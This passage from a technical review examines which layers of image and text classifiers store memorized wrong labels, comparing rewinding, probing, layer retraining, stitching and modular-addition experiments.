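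Rewinding an early layer of VGG-16 instead lowered the network's accuracy, and the further back the researchers went, the more accuracy it lost. The layer's weights from early epochs never worked better than its final weights. The weights of early layers also took longer to settle than those of late layers, although the class geometry of their activations settled first. These results don't fit a simple account in which early layers finish learning general features and later layers then memorize. Early weights kept changing while the network fitted the random labels, and some of these changes may have helped it do so, though a measure based on whole classes could miss them.

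### Why the network fits the noise late

Stephenson and colleagues also asked why the early layers seem unaffected by random labels. They ruled out vanishing gradients, a common problem in deep networks where the gradients become too small by the time they reach the early layers. In their measurements, the gradients in early layers did not become small until well after memorization.

Their own explanation concerns the start of training. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the training labels. For the weight from unit *j* in the last hidden layer to the score of class *c*, its gradient has two parts:

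$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{cj}} = -\big\langle P_{\text{label}}(c \mid x)\,(\phi_j(x) - \bar\phi_j)\big\rangle + \big\langle P_{\text{net}}(c \mid x)\,(\phi_j(x) - \bar\phi_j)\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the training set, and *φ_j*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, from which we subtract its average over all images. *P*_label is 1 if the image's training label is *c* and 0 otherwise. *P*_net is the probability the network gives to *c*.

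Before training, the network gives every class about the same probability, so the second part is a constant times the average deviation from the mean, which is zero. This leaves only the first part, which depends on whether images with the same label activate the unit in similar ways.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. With half of the labels randomized, about 250 of the images labeled "clock" are real clocks and about 250 are random pictures. Suppose the unit responds to round shapes, and its activation for clocks averages 0.5 above the overall mean, with a standard deviation of 1. The real clocks then push the weight in the same direction with an average strength of 0.5. The random pictures push it up and down about equally often, so their average push is only about 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 in either direction. The correct labels therefore have about eight times as much influence as the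 random ones.

In the earlier layers, each image's contribution also depends on how sensitive the output is to the unit. A network with small starting weights is nearly linear, so this sensitivity is about the same for every image and the random contributions still cancel. Their combined effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of training images *n* grows.

The cancellation doesn't last. As the network learns to predict the correct labels, *P*_net approaches *P*_label for the correctly labeled images, and the two parts of their gradient offset each other, while the mislabeled images still have large errors. Stephenson and colleagues found that the two groups of images contributed about equally to the total gradient in the last phase of training.

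This explains well when networks fit noise, but it does little to explain which layers fit it. Random contributions cancel in every layer at the start, so the cancellation doesn't explain why memorization would later happen mainly in the late layers. Stephenson and colleagues list the abrupt change with depth among the findings that still need an explanation, along with the similar gradient sizes in early and late layers.

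The argument also assumes that correct labels correlate with simple features of the input. In modular addition they don't, because the modular sum is independent of either number alone. This may help explain why Liu and Lu saw their network fit wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones on this task, but it cannot explain why they saw the same order on MNIST, where simple features do predict the digit.

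### Nearest neighbors and prediction depth

A simpler way to follow a label through a network is to use a probe, a small classifier fitted to one layer's activations to test what information they contain. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, probed successive layers of a wide residual network with two linear classifiers (logistic regression and a support vector machine) and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations and takes their most common label. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the probes' accuracy increased gradually from layer to layer when the network was trained on true labels, but when it was trained on random labels, the probes could predict the training labels only in the last layers.

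Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used the same nearest-neighbor probe to measure individual images. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which all later probes agree with the network's final prediction. For a mislabeled horse, the probes might give these labels:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Network's prediction |
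|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deer | horse | horse | ship | ship | ship |

The prediction depth is 3. If every probe agrees with the network, including the one on the raw pixels, the image's depth is 0.

They then randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained five VGG-16 networks. If a layer grouped images perfectly by true class, about 64% of a horse's neighbors would have the label "horse" (the 60% with untouched labels and a tenth of the rest), and only about 4% would have the label "ship". The probe would predict "horse" even for a horse labeled "ship". It can predict "ship" only after the network has moved that photograph close to other images labeled "ship".

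In the trained networks, the probes assigned more and more of the mislabeled images to their original class through the early layers. In later layers this reversed, and the probes came to predict the random labels instead. The network's own predictions changed in the same order during training. More generally, images with a small prediction depth were usually also those the network learned early.

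Baldock and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on correct labels. They trained 250 residual networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the training images. They then selected the 100 images whose predictions most clearly settled in late layers when the image was left out of training but in early layers when it was included. When these images were left out, the full networks classified 25% of them correctly, while a nearest-neighbor probe on the fourth layer classified 98% correctly. For most of these images, the later layers therefore replaced a correct early prediction with a wrong one. The 100 images are extreme cases, so the result does not mean that networks generally do better without their later layers.

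A late prediction does not prove that a network has memorized an image. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate, updates computed from the full training set, and a loss that does not reward confidence. The average margin between the two highest output scores was about 0.0002, compared with 16 after standard training. The activations for the training images grouped by class only in the last layers, even though the labels were not randomized. The researchers note that many unknown factors may have contributed. Still, random labels are evidently not the only cause of late predictions, and small margins may be one reason mislabeled images have them.

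### Agreement between a network and its neighbors

Cohen and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of the nearest-neighbor probe on its last hidden layer. In deep networks trained on true labels, the two predicted the same class for nearly 100% of test images.

They then took confidence into account by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

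$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here *p* is the share of the 30 neighbors with each label, and *q* is the network's probability for each label. If the neighbors are evenly split between "horse" and "ship" and the network also gives each 50%, the divergence is 0. If the network instead gives "ship" 99% and "horse" 1%, the divergence is about 1.6.

With random labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images until the network had fitted the whole training set. It then fell toward zero on the training images but rose on the test images and stayed high. The same thing happened with correct labels when the researchers provoked overfitting by training on only part of the data, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. The second case makes the result more convincing because it had no conflicting labels.

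The divergence may partly arise because memorizing networks become increasingly confident on unseen images. If an unseen image lies among training images with many different labels, a confident prediction will differ from that mixture whichever class the network predicts. The measurement is therefore a useful warning sign of overfitting, but it doesn't show where in the network memorization happens, since it uses only the last hidden layer and the output.

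### Intrinsic dimension

Another measure needs no labels at all. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them without losing much information. Points on a circle have two coordinates, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate them. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between each image's activations and those of its two nearest neighbors. If *μ* is the distance to the second neighbor divided by the distance to the first, then in *d* dimensions

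$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i},$$

where *n* is the number of images. In two dimensions, the second neighbor is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first for 44% of points. In ten dimensions, this is true of fewer than 2%. The method works on curved surfaces and assumes only that the density of points is roughly constant over these short distances. It tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so higher values are lower bounds.

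Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 published ImageNet classifiers. The dimension first rose, to between 100 and 120 in the VGG and residual networks, then fell toward the output. In the last hidden layer it ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values made fewer test errors (r = 0.94). But these networks differ in design and size, and all were trained on true labels, so the correlation does not test memorization.

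The researchers ran that test with a small convolutional network on MNIST. With true labels, the dimension fell from layer to layer. With shuffled labels, which the network fitted perfectly, the dimension rose in the second half of the network and came close to the maximum that ten output scores allow. Two networks that both fit their training data therefore differed clearly, again in the later layers, but this result comes from one small design on an easy dataset.

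This appears to contradict Stephenson and colleagues' finding that the dimension of the permuted classes fell in the last layers, but only because the two groups measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues took one class at a time and counted only the directions that matter for separating it from the others. Ansuini and colleagues used the distances between neighboring images and ignored the labels.

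Counting principal components would not have revealed the difference between a trained and an untrained network. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 components to cover 90% of the variance, but the intrinsic dimension was only about 18. The number of components changed with depth in much the same way in the trained and untrained networks, while the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly flat in the untrained one.

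### Do memorizing networks resemble one another?

A network can memorize arbitrary answers in more ways than it can learn a general rule, so networks that generalize should end up more alike. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained five networks on true labels and five on one shared set of random labels, all to near-zero training loss, and compared them layer by layer.

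It makes no sense to compare the units one by one, because two networks can spread the same information over their units in different ways. Canonical correlation analysis avoids this problem. It looks for a weighted sum of units in one network and a weighted sum in the other whose values rise and fall together as closely as possible over the images. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The distance between two layers is

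$$d = 1 - \sum_i a_i \rho_i,$$

where *ρᵢ* is the correlation of the *i*th pair. The weights *aᵢ* add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the layer's activity. If there are two pairs with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.22. A plain average would give 0.40, mostly because of a pair that matters little to the layer.

In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, whatever labels they were trained on. This agrees with the finding that first-layer weights adapt to the images under both true and random labels. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on random ones. Two networks that had memorized the same random labels differed from each other as much as a memorizing network differed from a generalizing one. The output probabilities of the memorizing networks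 agreed on the training images but not on test images.

This last result matches the disagreement on unseen images that Attri and Guth reported in October 2026. They compared that disagreement with the level expected if each network's top class were chosen independently at random. With random pixels in place of photographs, the disagreement was close to that level. With photographs and random labels, it was somewhat lower, so these networks still agree slightly more often than chance on unseen photographs. Attri and Guth compared only outputs, so their experiment can't show in which layer the networks begin to differ.

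The difference in the hidden layers may depend on the amount of label noise and the size of the networks. Umar and colleagues also compared networks trained from different starting weights on the same partly random labels. As the networks got larger, one network's hidden activations became almost fully predictable from another's at every noise level tested, but its output scores did not.

Similarity also depends on training settings. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio compared the eighth layers of 200 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and found five clusters corresponding to the learning rates. Almost the same clusters had appeared in the earlier ablation experiment, where the networks seemed to jump between levels of reliance on single units. The learning rate therefore probably explains those jumps, and the correlation within clusters is the better evidence that networks more robust to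 ablation generalize better.

### Where a label is readable and where it is stored

These measurements show the depth at which a network starts to represent images with the same random label similarly. In most of the convolutional networks tested, this happens in the last few layers. The measurements do not show which weights hold the information that causes it.

Suppose a photograph of a horse is labeled "ship", and a unit in an early layer responds to an unusual patch of its background. This unit is one of hundreds, so its activation hardly changes the photograph's position, and the 30 nearest neighbors are still horses. The following layers amplify the signal until, near the output, it is strong enough to move the photograph among the images labeled "ship". The weights that recognize the photograph are in the early layer, and without them the network would no longer predict "ship", but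 a probe would place the change in the last layers.

Information can be readable from a layer's activations without being stored in that layer. Becker and colleagues assigned random tags to training images and, in one version of their experiment, attached a separate output layer after each block of a vision transformer, instead of only at the end. The layer attached after the first block recovered almost none of the tags, while those attached after later blocks recovered many. Only the attached layers received any training signal from the tags, so the transformer blocks cannot have stored them. The tags became more readable with depth because the later activations made it easier for a linear layer to tell individual images apart. The researchers, however, interpret the result as showing where the network memorizes.

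Rewinding gives stronger evidence than observation because it changes the network. It shows that the memorized labels depend on changes made to the last convolutional layer late in training. But if fitting a label takes several layers in sequence, disrupting the last one can erase the label even when earlier layers hold much of the information. To locate the memorized information, researchers have to compare how changing or retraining different layers affects individual memorized examples. Such experiments have since challenged the view that memorization is confined to the last layers.

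## Does changing or retraining single layers confirm it?

Experiments that change one layer at a time mostly do not confirm that memorization happens in the last layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) altered single layers of image classifiers. The networks still predicted their memorized labels after changes to most layers, including the last few. Replacing several layers at once does more damage, but researchers who have done this disagree about which layers matter most.

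Maini and colleagues trained two residual networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, whose names give their layer counts, and a small vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes words. They used the CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) datasets. They usually gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained for 50 epochs, and they repeated the tests with 5% and 20%. In the two larger designs they treated each block of layers as one layer, so a "layer" in those models can contain many weight matrices.

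### How hard mislabeled images push on each layer

Gradient accounting measures how strongly different examples push on a layer's weights during training. At each epoch, Maini and colleagues compared the length of the gradient from the clean images with that from the mislabeled ones. The mislabeled images were a tenth of the data but contributed about as much as all the clean images together, so their average push per image was about nine times as strong. This was true in every layer.

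The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, −1 for opposite ones) stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30. Maini and colleagues say the network learned the wrong labels during this period, and they conclude that, at the level of whole layers, learning those labels works against learning the clean examples.

These two findings are not independent. The gradient that updates a layer is the sum of the clean part *g_c* and the noisy part *g_n*, and its squared length is

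$$\|g_c + g_n\|^2 = \|g_c\|^2 + \|g_n\|^2 + 2\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_n\|\cos\theta.$$

If both parts have length 1, their sum has length 0.71 when their cosine is −0.75 and 0.32 when it is −0.95. Near a minimum of the training loss, the sum is close to zero in every layer, so the two parts must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions wherever the network stores the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues found the sum to be much smaller than either part. Stephenson and colleagues had also seen that, late in training, the two groups of images contribute about equally, yet they placed memorization in the last layers. This agreement about the gradients therefore doesn't show where memorization happens.

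Gradients are also unreliable for locating memorization when the right answer is known. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) tested several methods on 12-layer text classifiers, allowing only two layers to change during training on the task with wrong labels. The gradient method ranked one of those two layers highest in just over 60% of cases, compared with 17% for a random guess. Probing did about as well. Swapping or retraining layers gave the right answer almost every time, although the test favored these methods because it confined memorization to whole layers.

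### Rewinding, scored on the wrong labels

Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch and measured accuracy separately on the clean and mislabeled training images. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabeled images. Before epoch 30, the networks had reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, but they kept their memorized labels when a single layer was rewound to a checkpoint from before epoch 30.

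How much this proves depends on how much the layer had already learned by the checkpoint. The statement that accuracy stayed below 20% until epoch 30 is hard to reconcile with the statement that the network learned the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30. The learning rate also peaked at epoch 10, so a layer may already have been close to its final weights by, say, epoch 25. Maini and colleagues point out that layers learn at different speeds and that this could distort the comparison.

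Different layers mattered in different cases. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for mislabeled images also tended to matter for clean ones, so damaging such a layer may erase wrong labels only because the network needs that layer to classify images in general.

### Retraining a layer on clean images only

The third experiment removes the problem of learning speed. Suppose a network has memorized the label "ship" for a photograph of a horse. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the other layers, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on only the correctly labeled images. If the network then predicts "ship" for the horse again, the retrained layer can't have learned this from the photograph, which wasn't in its retraining data, so the frozen layers must have held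 enough information to bring the label back.

This is possible because the layers after the reset one are frozen and still tuned to the old layer's activations. To classify the clean images correctly, the new layer has to learn to produce similar activations. If it also passes on whatever distinguishes the mislabeled photograph, the frozen layers can produce the same wrong label as before.

For most layers, including the last few, retraining brought accuracy on the mislabeled images to nearly 100%. Failure to recover the wrong labels would not show that a layer was necessary, because many different weights fit the clean images and only some of them restore those labels. For example, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% during retraining of layer 5 in the ResNet-9 trained on MNIST, but ended below 10%.

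Maini and colleagues count peak accuracy on the mislabeled images as proof that the layer is redundant, even though the network later stopped producing the wrong labels. This is fair, because picking the best of 20 checkpoints can convey only about 4 bits of information about those labels, far too little to explain 70% accuracy on 6,000 mislabeled images. But by the same logic, the experiment does not fully support their remark that layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9 were important for memorizing mislabeled images.

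They also tested unusual but correctly labeled images, without adding label noise. They used the C-score to find images that a network would get right less than half the time without training on them. When they reset any one layer of a ResNet-9 and retrained that layer on the typical images alone, the network could again reach 100% accuracy on the unusual ones. The network would have got some of these images right by generalizing, but not all. So single layers can be redundant even without the conflicting labels that added noise creates.

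### Redundant alone, needed together

Several layers can together hold a whole memory even if each is redundant by itself. Suppose the general features of the horse photograph give "horse" a lead of 5 points over "ship", and three layers each add 3 points to "ship". "Ship" then wins by 9 to 5. It still wins by 6 to 5 without one of the three layers, but loses by 5 to 3 without two of them. A test of single layers would therefore find all three redundant.

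In real networks, layers that can be reset individually with little harm can still do damage when reset together. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the method of resetting layers after training and measured test error on correctly labeled data. In a 152-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one typical block to its starting weights raised the error only from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. But when they reset all the individually harmless blocks at once, the network no longer classified well. It performed much better when they reset a selected set of about half the layers. These results concern test error, not memorized labels, but they show that adding up single-layer results can be misleading.

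Dankers and Titov ran the equivalent test on memorized labels, changing up to 12 neighboring layers at once. They fine-tuned four small language models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the training labels wrong. They either retrained layers on clean examples, as Maini and colleagues had done, or swapped in the same layers from a model trained on the original labels. In most cases, changing any one layer had less than 15% of the effect of changing all 12. They examined OPT more closely on two tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and judging whether a film review is positive. In both, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to erase the wrong labels completely.

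Single-layer experiments therefore rule out the idea that a network stores its memorized labels in one indispensable layer, such as the last, but they are compatible with storage spread over many layers. Maini and colleagues favor the view that each memorized example depends on a few neurons scattered through the network.

### Why the two rewinding results differ

In two experiments that differ in almost every respect, Stephenson and colleagues found that rewinding the last convolutional layer largely undid the effects of memorization, while Maini and colleagues found that rewinding the final layers left the memorized labels in place.

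| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured on | test images | clean and mislabeled training images |
| Label noise | 50% of labels randomized | usually 10% of labels wrong |
| Main networks | VGG-16 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Main dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Training | 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Effect of rewinding a late layer | over 90% of the best test accuracy restored | few memorized labels lost |

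The difference in the top row may be enough to explain the results. The network hasn't memorized labels for test images, so memorization affects a test image only when its resemblance to a mislabeled training image pulls it toward the wrong class. Suppose "ship" leads "horse" by 8 points for a horse that was labeled "ship" in training, and by 1 point for a similar horse in the test set. If rewinding a layer takes 2 points from both leads, test accuracy recovers because the network now classifies the test horse correctly, but it still predicts the memorized label "ship" for the training horse.

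The other differences could matter too. Storing random labels for half of CIFAR-100 takes about 166,000 bits (25,000 choices among 100 classes). Storing them for a tenth of CIFAR-10 takes about a tenth as much. A network with so little to store may have room for several copies of each label, which would make single layers easier to replace. The much longer training in the first experiment also gave the last layers more time to adapt to the noise.

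Architecture affects any test of single layers, because most of the signal in a residual network can bypass a damaged block, while VGG has no such bypass. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that VGG networks trained on correct labels are sensitive to resetting their early layers but not their late ones, while residual networks have sensitive layers throughout. Good test accuracy after rewinding a late VGG layer is therefore less surprising than it looks, although this doesn't explain why accuracy rose. Architecture also can't account for the whole disagreement, because Stephenson and colleagues improved test accuracy in an 18-layer residual network too, by rewinding either of its last two layers.

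### Joining the layers of two networks

Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, attribute a larger role to deeper layers. Stitching feeds the activations from the first layers of one network into the remaining layers of another, usually through a small connecting layer. They compared a network trained on partly wrong labels with one trained on correct labels, using three residual networks and a custom convolutional one on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

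Removing the noise from the early layers of the noisy network greatly reduced memorization and improved generalization. Cleaning the layers up to a certain depth was enough for the network to generalize about as well as the clean one. When the early layers were noisy and the deeper ones clean, the network could not memorize perfectly. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper layers play the dominant role in memorization.

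Imperfect memorization in this arrangement shows that the deeper layers are necessary for some labels, but not that they matter more than the early layers. Cleaning the early layers also had a drastic effect. If early layers single out a photograph and deeper layers connect it to the wrong class, replacing either part will cause the network to lose labels.

None of this contradicts the retraining results. Maini and colleagues replaced one layer and kept all the deeper ones, which could still connect the photograph to its label, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed the whole deeper part of the network.

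### Moving memorization to another depth

Changing the training loss can shift the depth at which a network makes individual images recognizable. Becker and colleagues measured how well a simple output layer could predict random tags from each block of a vision transformer. To try to suppress this ability, they added a penalty to the training loss that grew when the tags were easy to predict from the last of the 12 blocks. Tag accuracy dropped sharply in that block and fell in blocks 10 and 11, but rose in blocks 2 to 6.

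The tags are only a stand-in for memorized labels, but the two are connected. When Becker and colleagues gave 10% of ImageNet training images wrong labels, the penalty reduced accuracy on those images, but accuracy on the correctly labeled images stayed high.

They also applied the penalty to block 8 alone. With a strong enough penalty, tag accuracy at that block fell almost to zero, but it recovered quickly in the following blocks. Block 9 receives only the output of block 8, so the details that distinguish one image from another must have passed through block 8 in a form that the simple output layer couldn't decode. Low tag accuracy at some depth therefore doesn't mean the information is absent there.

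Becker and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort questions by topic. Its tag accuracy peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then declined, whereas the vision transformer's kept rising toward the final layers. They suggest RoBERTa may be too large for the dataset. The difference could equally reflect the switch from images to text or RoBERTa's earlier training on other text.

### Different tasks, different layers

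Dankers and Titov had already found that the answer varies with the task. To compare tasks, they summarized the layers' importance in a single number, a center of gravity:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i\, i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i = 1.$$

The weight *αᵢ* is layer *i*'s share of the total effect on the wrong labels. If all 12 layers were equally important, *C* would be 6.5. The actual values were close to 6.5 but generally somewhat lower, so early layers mattered more. The four models ranked the tasks in a similar order, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.85 for layer retraining. Early layers were most important for tasks such as judging whether one statement follows from another, and deeper layers played a larger part in some topic and hate-speech tasks.

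The better a model generalized on a task, the deeper it tended to memorize. Over all models, Dankers and Titov's generalization score correlated with memorization depth at between 0.56 and 0.75, depending on how they measured depth. A possible reason is that a model with good general features first moves a mislabeled text toward its true class, and only later layers can then pull it away. Late memorization would then be a feature of tasks that a network has learned well, rather than of networks in general. But 12 tasks are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

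Dankers and Titov took two classes at a time, drew a line between the average activations of each, and tracked where the mislabeled texts fell along it from the first layer to the last. The texts moved gradually from their original class to the one they had been given, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers with layers from the clean model prevented this shift in every task, while replacing the top six prevented it in only a few.

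This result partly reflects the order of the layers. A change near the input affects everything that follows, so it can prevent the drift toward the wrong class, while a change near the output comes after some of that drift has already happened. A layer can therefore seem important because it acts early, even if it stores no more of the label than a later one. In a model with 24 layers, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

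### Disagreements about facts and about "where"

Much of the dispute comes from using "where" to mean different things. It can mean the depth at which a wrong label becomes readable, and the experiments of Maini and colleagues do not challenge the earlier findings about that. It can also mean the layer without which the network would forget the label, though there is usually no such single layer. A third meaning is the set of layers that together carry the label, which can be more than half the network.

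Dankers and Titov found that probes trained to tell mislabeled texts from correctly labeled ones pointed to deeper layers than swapping and retraining layers did in the same models, so the apparent location of memorization depends on the method. Memorization can also be concentrated in a type of layer rather than at a particular depth. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that vision transformers memorize mainly in their fully connected layers, which occur in every block.

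One factual disagreement is whether early or deep layers matter more when researchers replace several at once. Dankers and Titov's swaps suggest that early layers matter more, while Gupta and colleagues argue for deep ones. The two studies trained their networks on different data, and the text models had also learned from large amounts of other text before seeing any wrong labels. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

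Another open question is whether rewinding the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 trained by Stephenson and colleagues would erase its memorized labels or only improve its test accuracy. Testing the rewound network on both its mislabeled training images and the test set would answer this. If it still predicted the wrong labels, the two rewinding results would be compatible. If it no longer did, the last layers would be necessary for memorization in at least some networks, and the question would be whether this was due to the architecture, the amount of noise or the length of training.

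## Can one network hold both a memorized and a general solution?

One network can hold both a memorized and a general solution. A network that has memorized thousands of wrong labels may classify new images badly, yet a simple calculation on its hidden activations can often recover the correct classes of those images. This goes further than the finding that early layers group mislabeled training images by their true class, because it concerns images outside the training set. The clearest evidence comes from modular arithmetic, where researchers know what the general solution looks like and can separate it from the memorized exceptions.

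### Correct classes behind wrong predictions

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly random labels and then fitted a probe to each layer. For each class, the probe takes the layer's activations for all training images with that label and finds the principal components that account for 99% of their variance. These components span a flat subspace through the origin. For a new image with activations *x*, the probe projects *x* onto each class's subspace and measures the angle between *x* and its projection *P_c x*:

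$$\cos\theta_c = \frac{\|P_c\, x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The probe predicts the class that makes the smallest angle with the image's activations. Suppose a layer has two units, "ship" images lie along the direction (1, 0), and "horse" images lie along (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (1, 2) is 63 degrees from the ship line and 10 degrees from the horse line, so the probe predicts "horse".

The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, so it has no information that the network lacks. The table shows how much the probe's test accuracy in the best layer exceeded the network's, as a percentage of the network's accuracy.

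| Network and dataset | 20% random labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11 | 32 | 75 | 160 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 7 | 34 | 85 | 189 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 34 | 53 | 65 | 45 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 20 | 67 | 119 |

These are relative gains. In absolute terms, with 80% random labels, the MNIST network classified 34% of test images correctly, while the probe classified over 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 25% and about 75%. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the probe's accuracy but can't explain gaps of about 50 points.

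As with the nearest-neighbor probes, this can work because correctly labeled images are still the largest group within each label. With 80% random labels and ten classes, 28% of the images labeled "3" are real threes, while each other digit makes up only 8%. The network, in contrast, has to fit every label.

It is less clear how much of this ability comes from training. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, the same researchers found that the probe was already well above chance in networks with random, untrained weights. At high noise levels, the probe was more accurate on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 than the network itself ever became with training. Some of the hidden ability is therefore just information in the images that random weights preserve. But in many networks the probe did better on later layers than on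 the raw pixels, so training on mostly wrong labels had still improved the activations.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the reverse experiment, using random labels to build a probe for networks trained on true labels. In some cases, the probe reproduced many of the random labels. The networks had never seen these labels, so here too the probe recovered information the networks had not stored.

### Moving the hidden ability into the output

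During training, the probe's test accuracy usually rose with the network's and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell steeply as it fitted the random labels, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less and leveled off. In most networks, by contrast, a logistic regression probe's test accuracy fell along with the network's in at least one or two layers. The researchers suggest that this is because logistic regression, like the network, is optimized to fit the corrupted labels. In their first paper, however, several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, had reached broadly similar accuracies.

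The follow-up then tested whether the network itself could use the hidden information. The angle probe is a quadratic classifier, since it depends on squared activations, and an ordinary output layer can't reproduce it. The researchers therefore built a linear version with one vector *v_c* per class, the first principal component of that class's activations, pointing toward the class average. The score for class *c* is

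$$s_c = v_c \cdot x.$$

An output layer calculates the same kind of sum, so the researchers replaced its weights with these vectors, set its biases to zero, and changed nothing else. In most networks, this raised test accuracy in the later part of training without any retraining. ResNet-18 was the main exception, because its last hidden layer gave the probes no advantage over the network.

In the networks that improved, the last hidden layer still separated unseen images by their true classes, but the output weights made poor use of this separation. That fits the earlier result that resetting the final layer of a residual network can raise test accuracy.

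### A rule and its exceptions in modular addition

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to add numbers modulo 97. They trained it on half of all possible pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

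The general solution to this task uses waves. The hidden units in this network square their input instead of applying a ReLU, which makes it possible to write down an exact solution. Unit *k* has a frequency *σ_k*, and its weights for the two inputs *m* and *n* and for the answer *q* are cosines:

$$U_k(m) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma_k}{p}m + \phi_k\right), \quad V_k(n) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma_k}{p}n + \psi_k\right), \quad W_k(q) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma_k}{p}q + \phi_k + \psi_k\right).$$

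Squaring *U* + *V* produces the product of the two input cosines, and a product of cosines contains the cosine of the summed angles. The unit's activation therefore contains a wave that depends on *m* + *n*. After multiplication by the output weights, the terms with random phases cancel over many units, and the score for answer *q* is proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\sigma_k}{p}(m+n-q)\right).$$

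For example, 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. For *q* = 13, the bracket equals 97, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as possible. For any other answer, the cosines differ across frequencies and largely cancel.

A unit that takes part in this solution has periodic weights. Doshi and colleagues measured periodicity with the inverse participation ratio, which they calculated from the Fourier transform $\tilde w$ of a unit's weights:

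$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde w_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde w_j|^2\right)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if a single frequency has all the power and 1/4 if four frequencies share it equally. In the network that had learned both the rule and the exceptions, the units split into a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group, although nobody had assigned units to the rule or the exceptions in advance.

The researchers confirmed this division by removing units. When they removed the least periodic units first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers in its training data but remained highly accurate on the correct training answers and unseen pairs. When they removed the most periodic units first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and the network still reproduced the wrong answers.

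At suitable strengths, weight decay and dropout made almost all units periodic. Test accuracy reached 100%, while training accuracy stopped near 65% because the network gave correct answers for the mislabeled training pairs. Batch normalization left the non-periodic units in place but reduced their influence on the output. Morcos and colleagues had found that networks could still memorize MNIST labels under dropout, but those labels were fully random, so there was no rule to learn instead. The effect also depends on the architecture, since only weight decay made a transformer and a three-layer ReLU network ignore all the wrong labels.

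### When the same units do both jobs

The division between units was less clean in Liu and Lu's ReLU networks, which were trained to add numbers modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Liu and Lu filtered the weights instead of removing units. For each unit, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept that frequency in the input and output weights, and deleted everything else. This raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. A second network built from the deleted parts still gave many of the memorized wrong answers but did poorly on unseen pairs.

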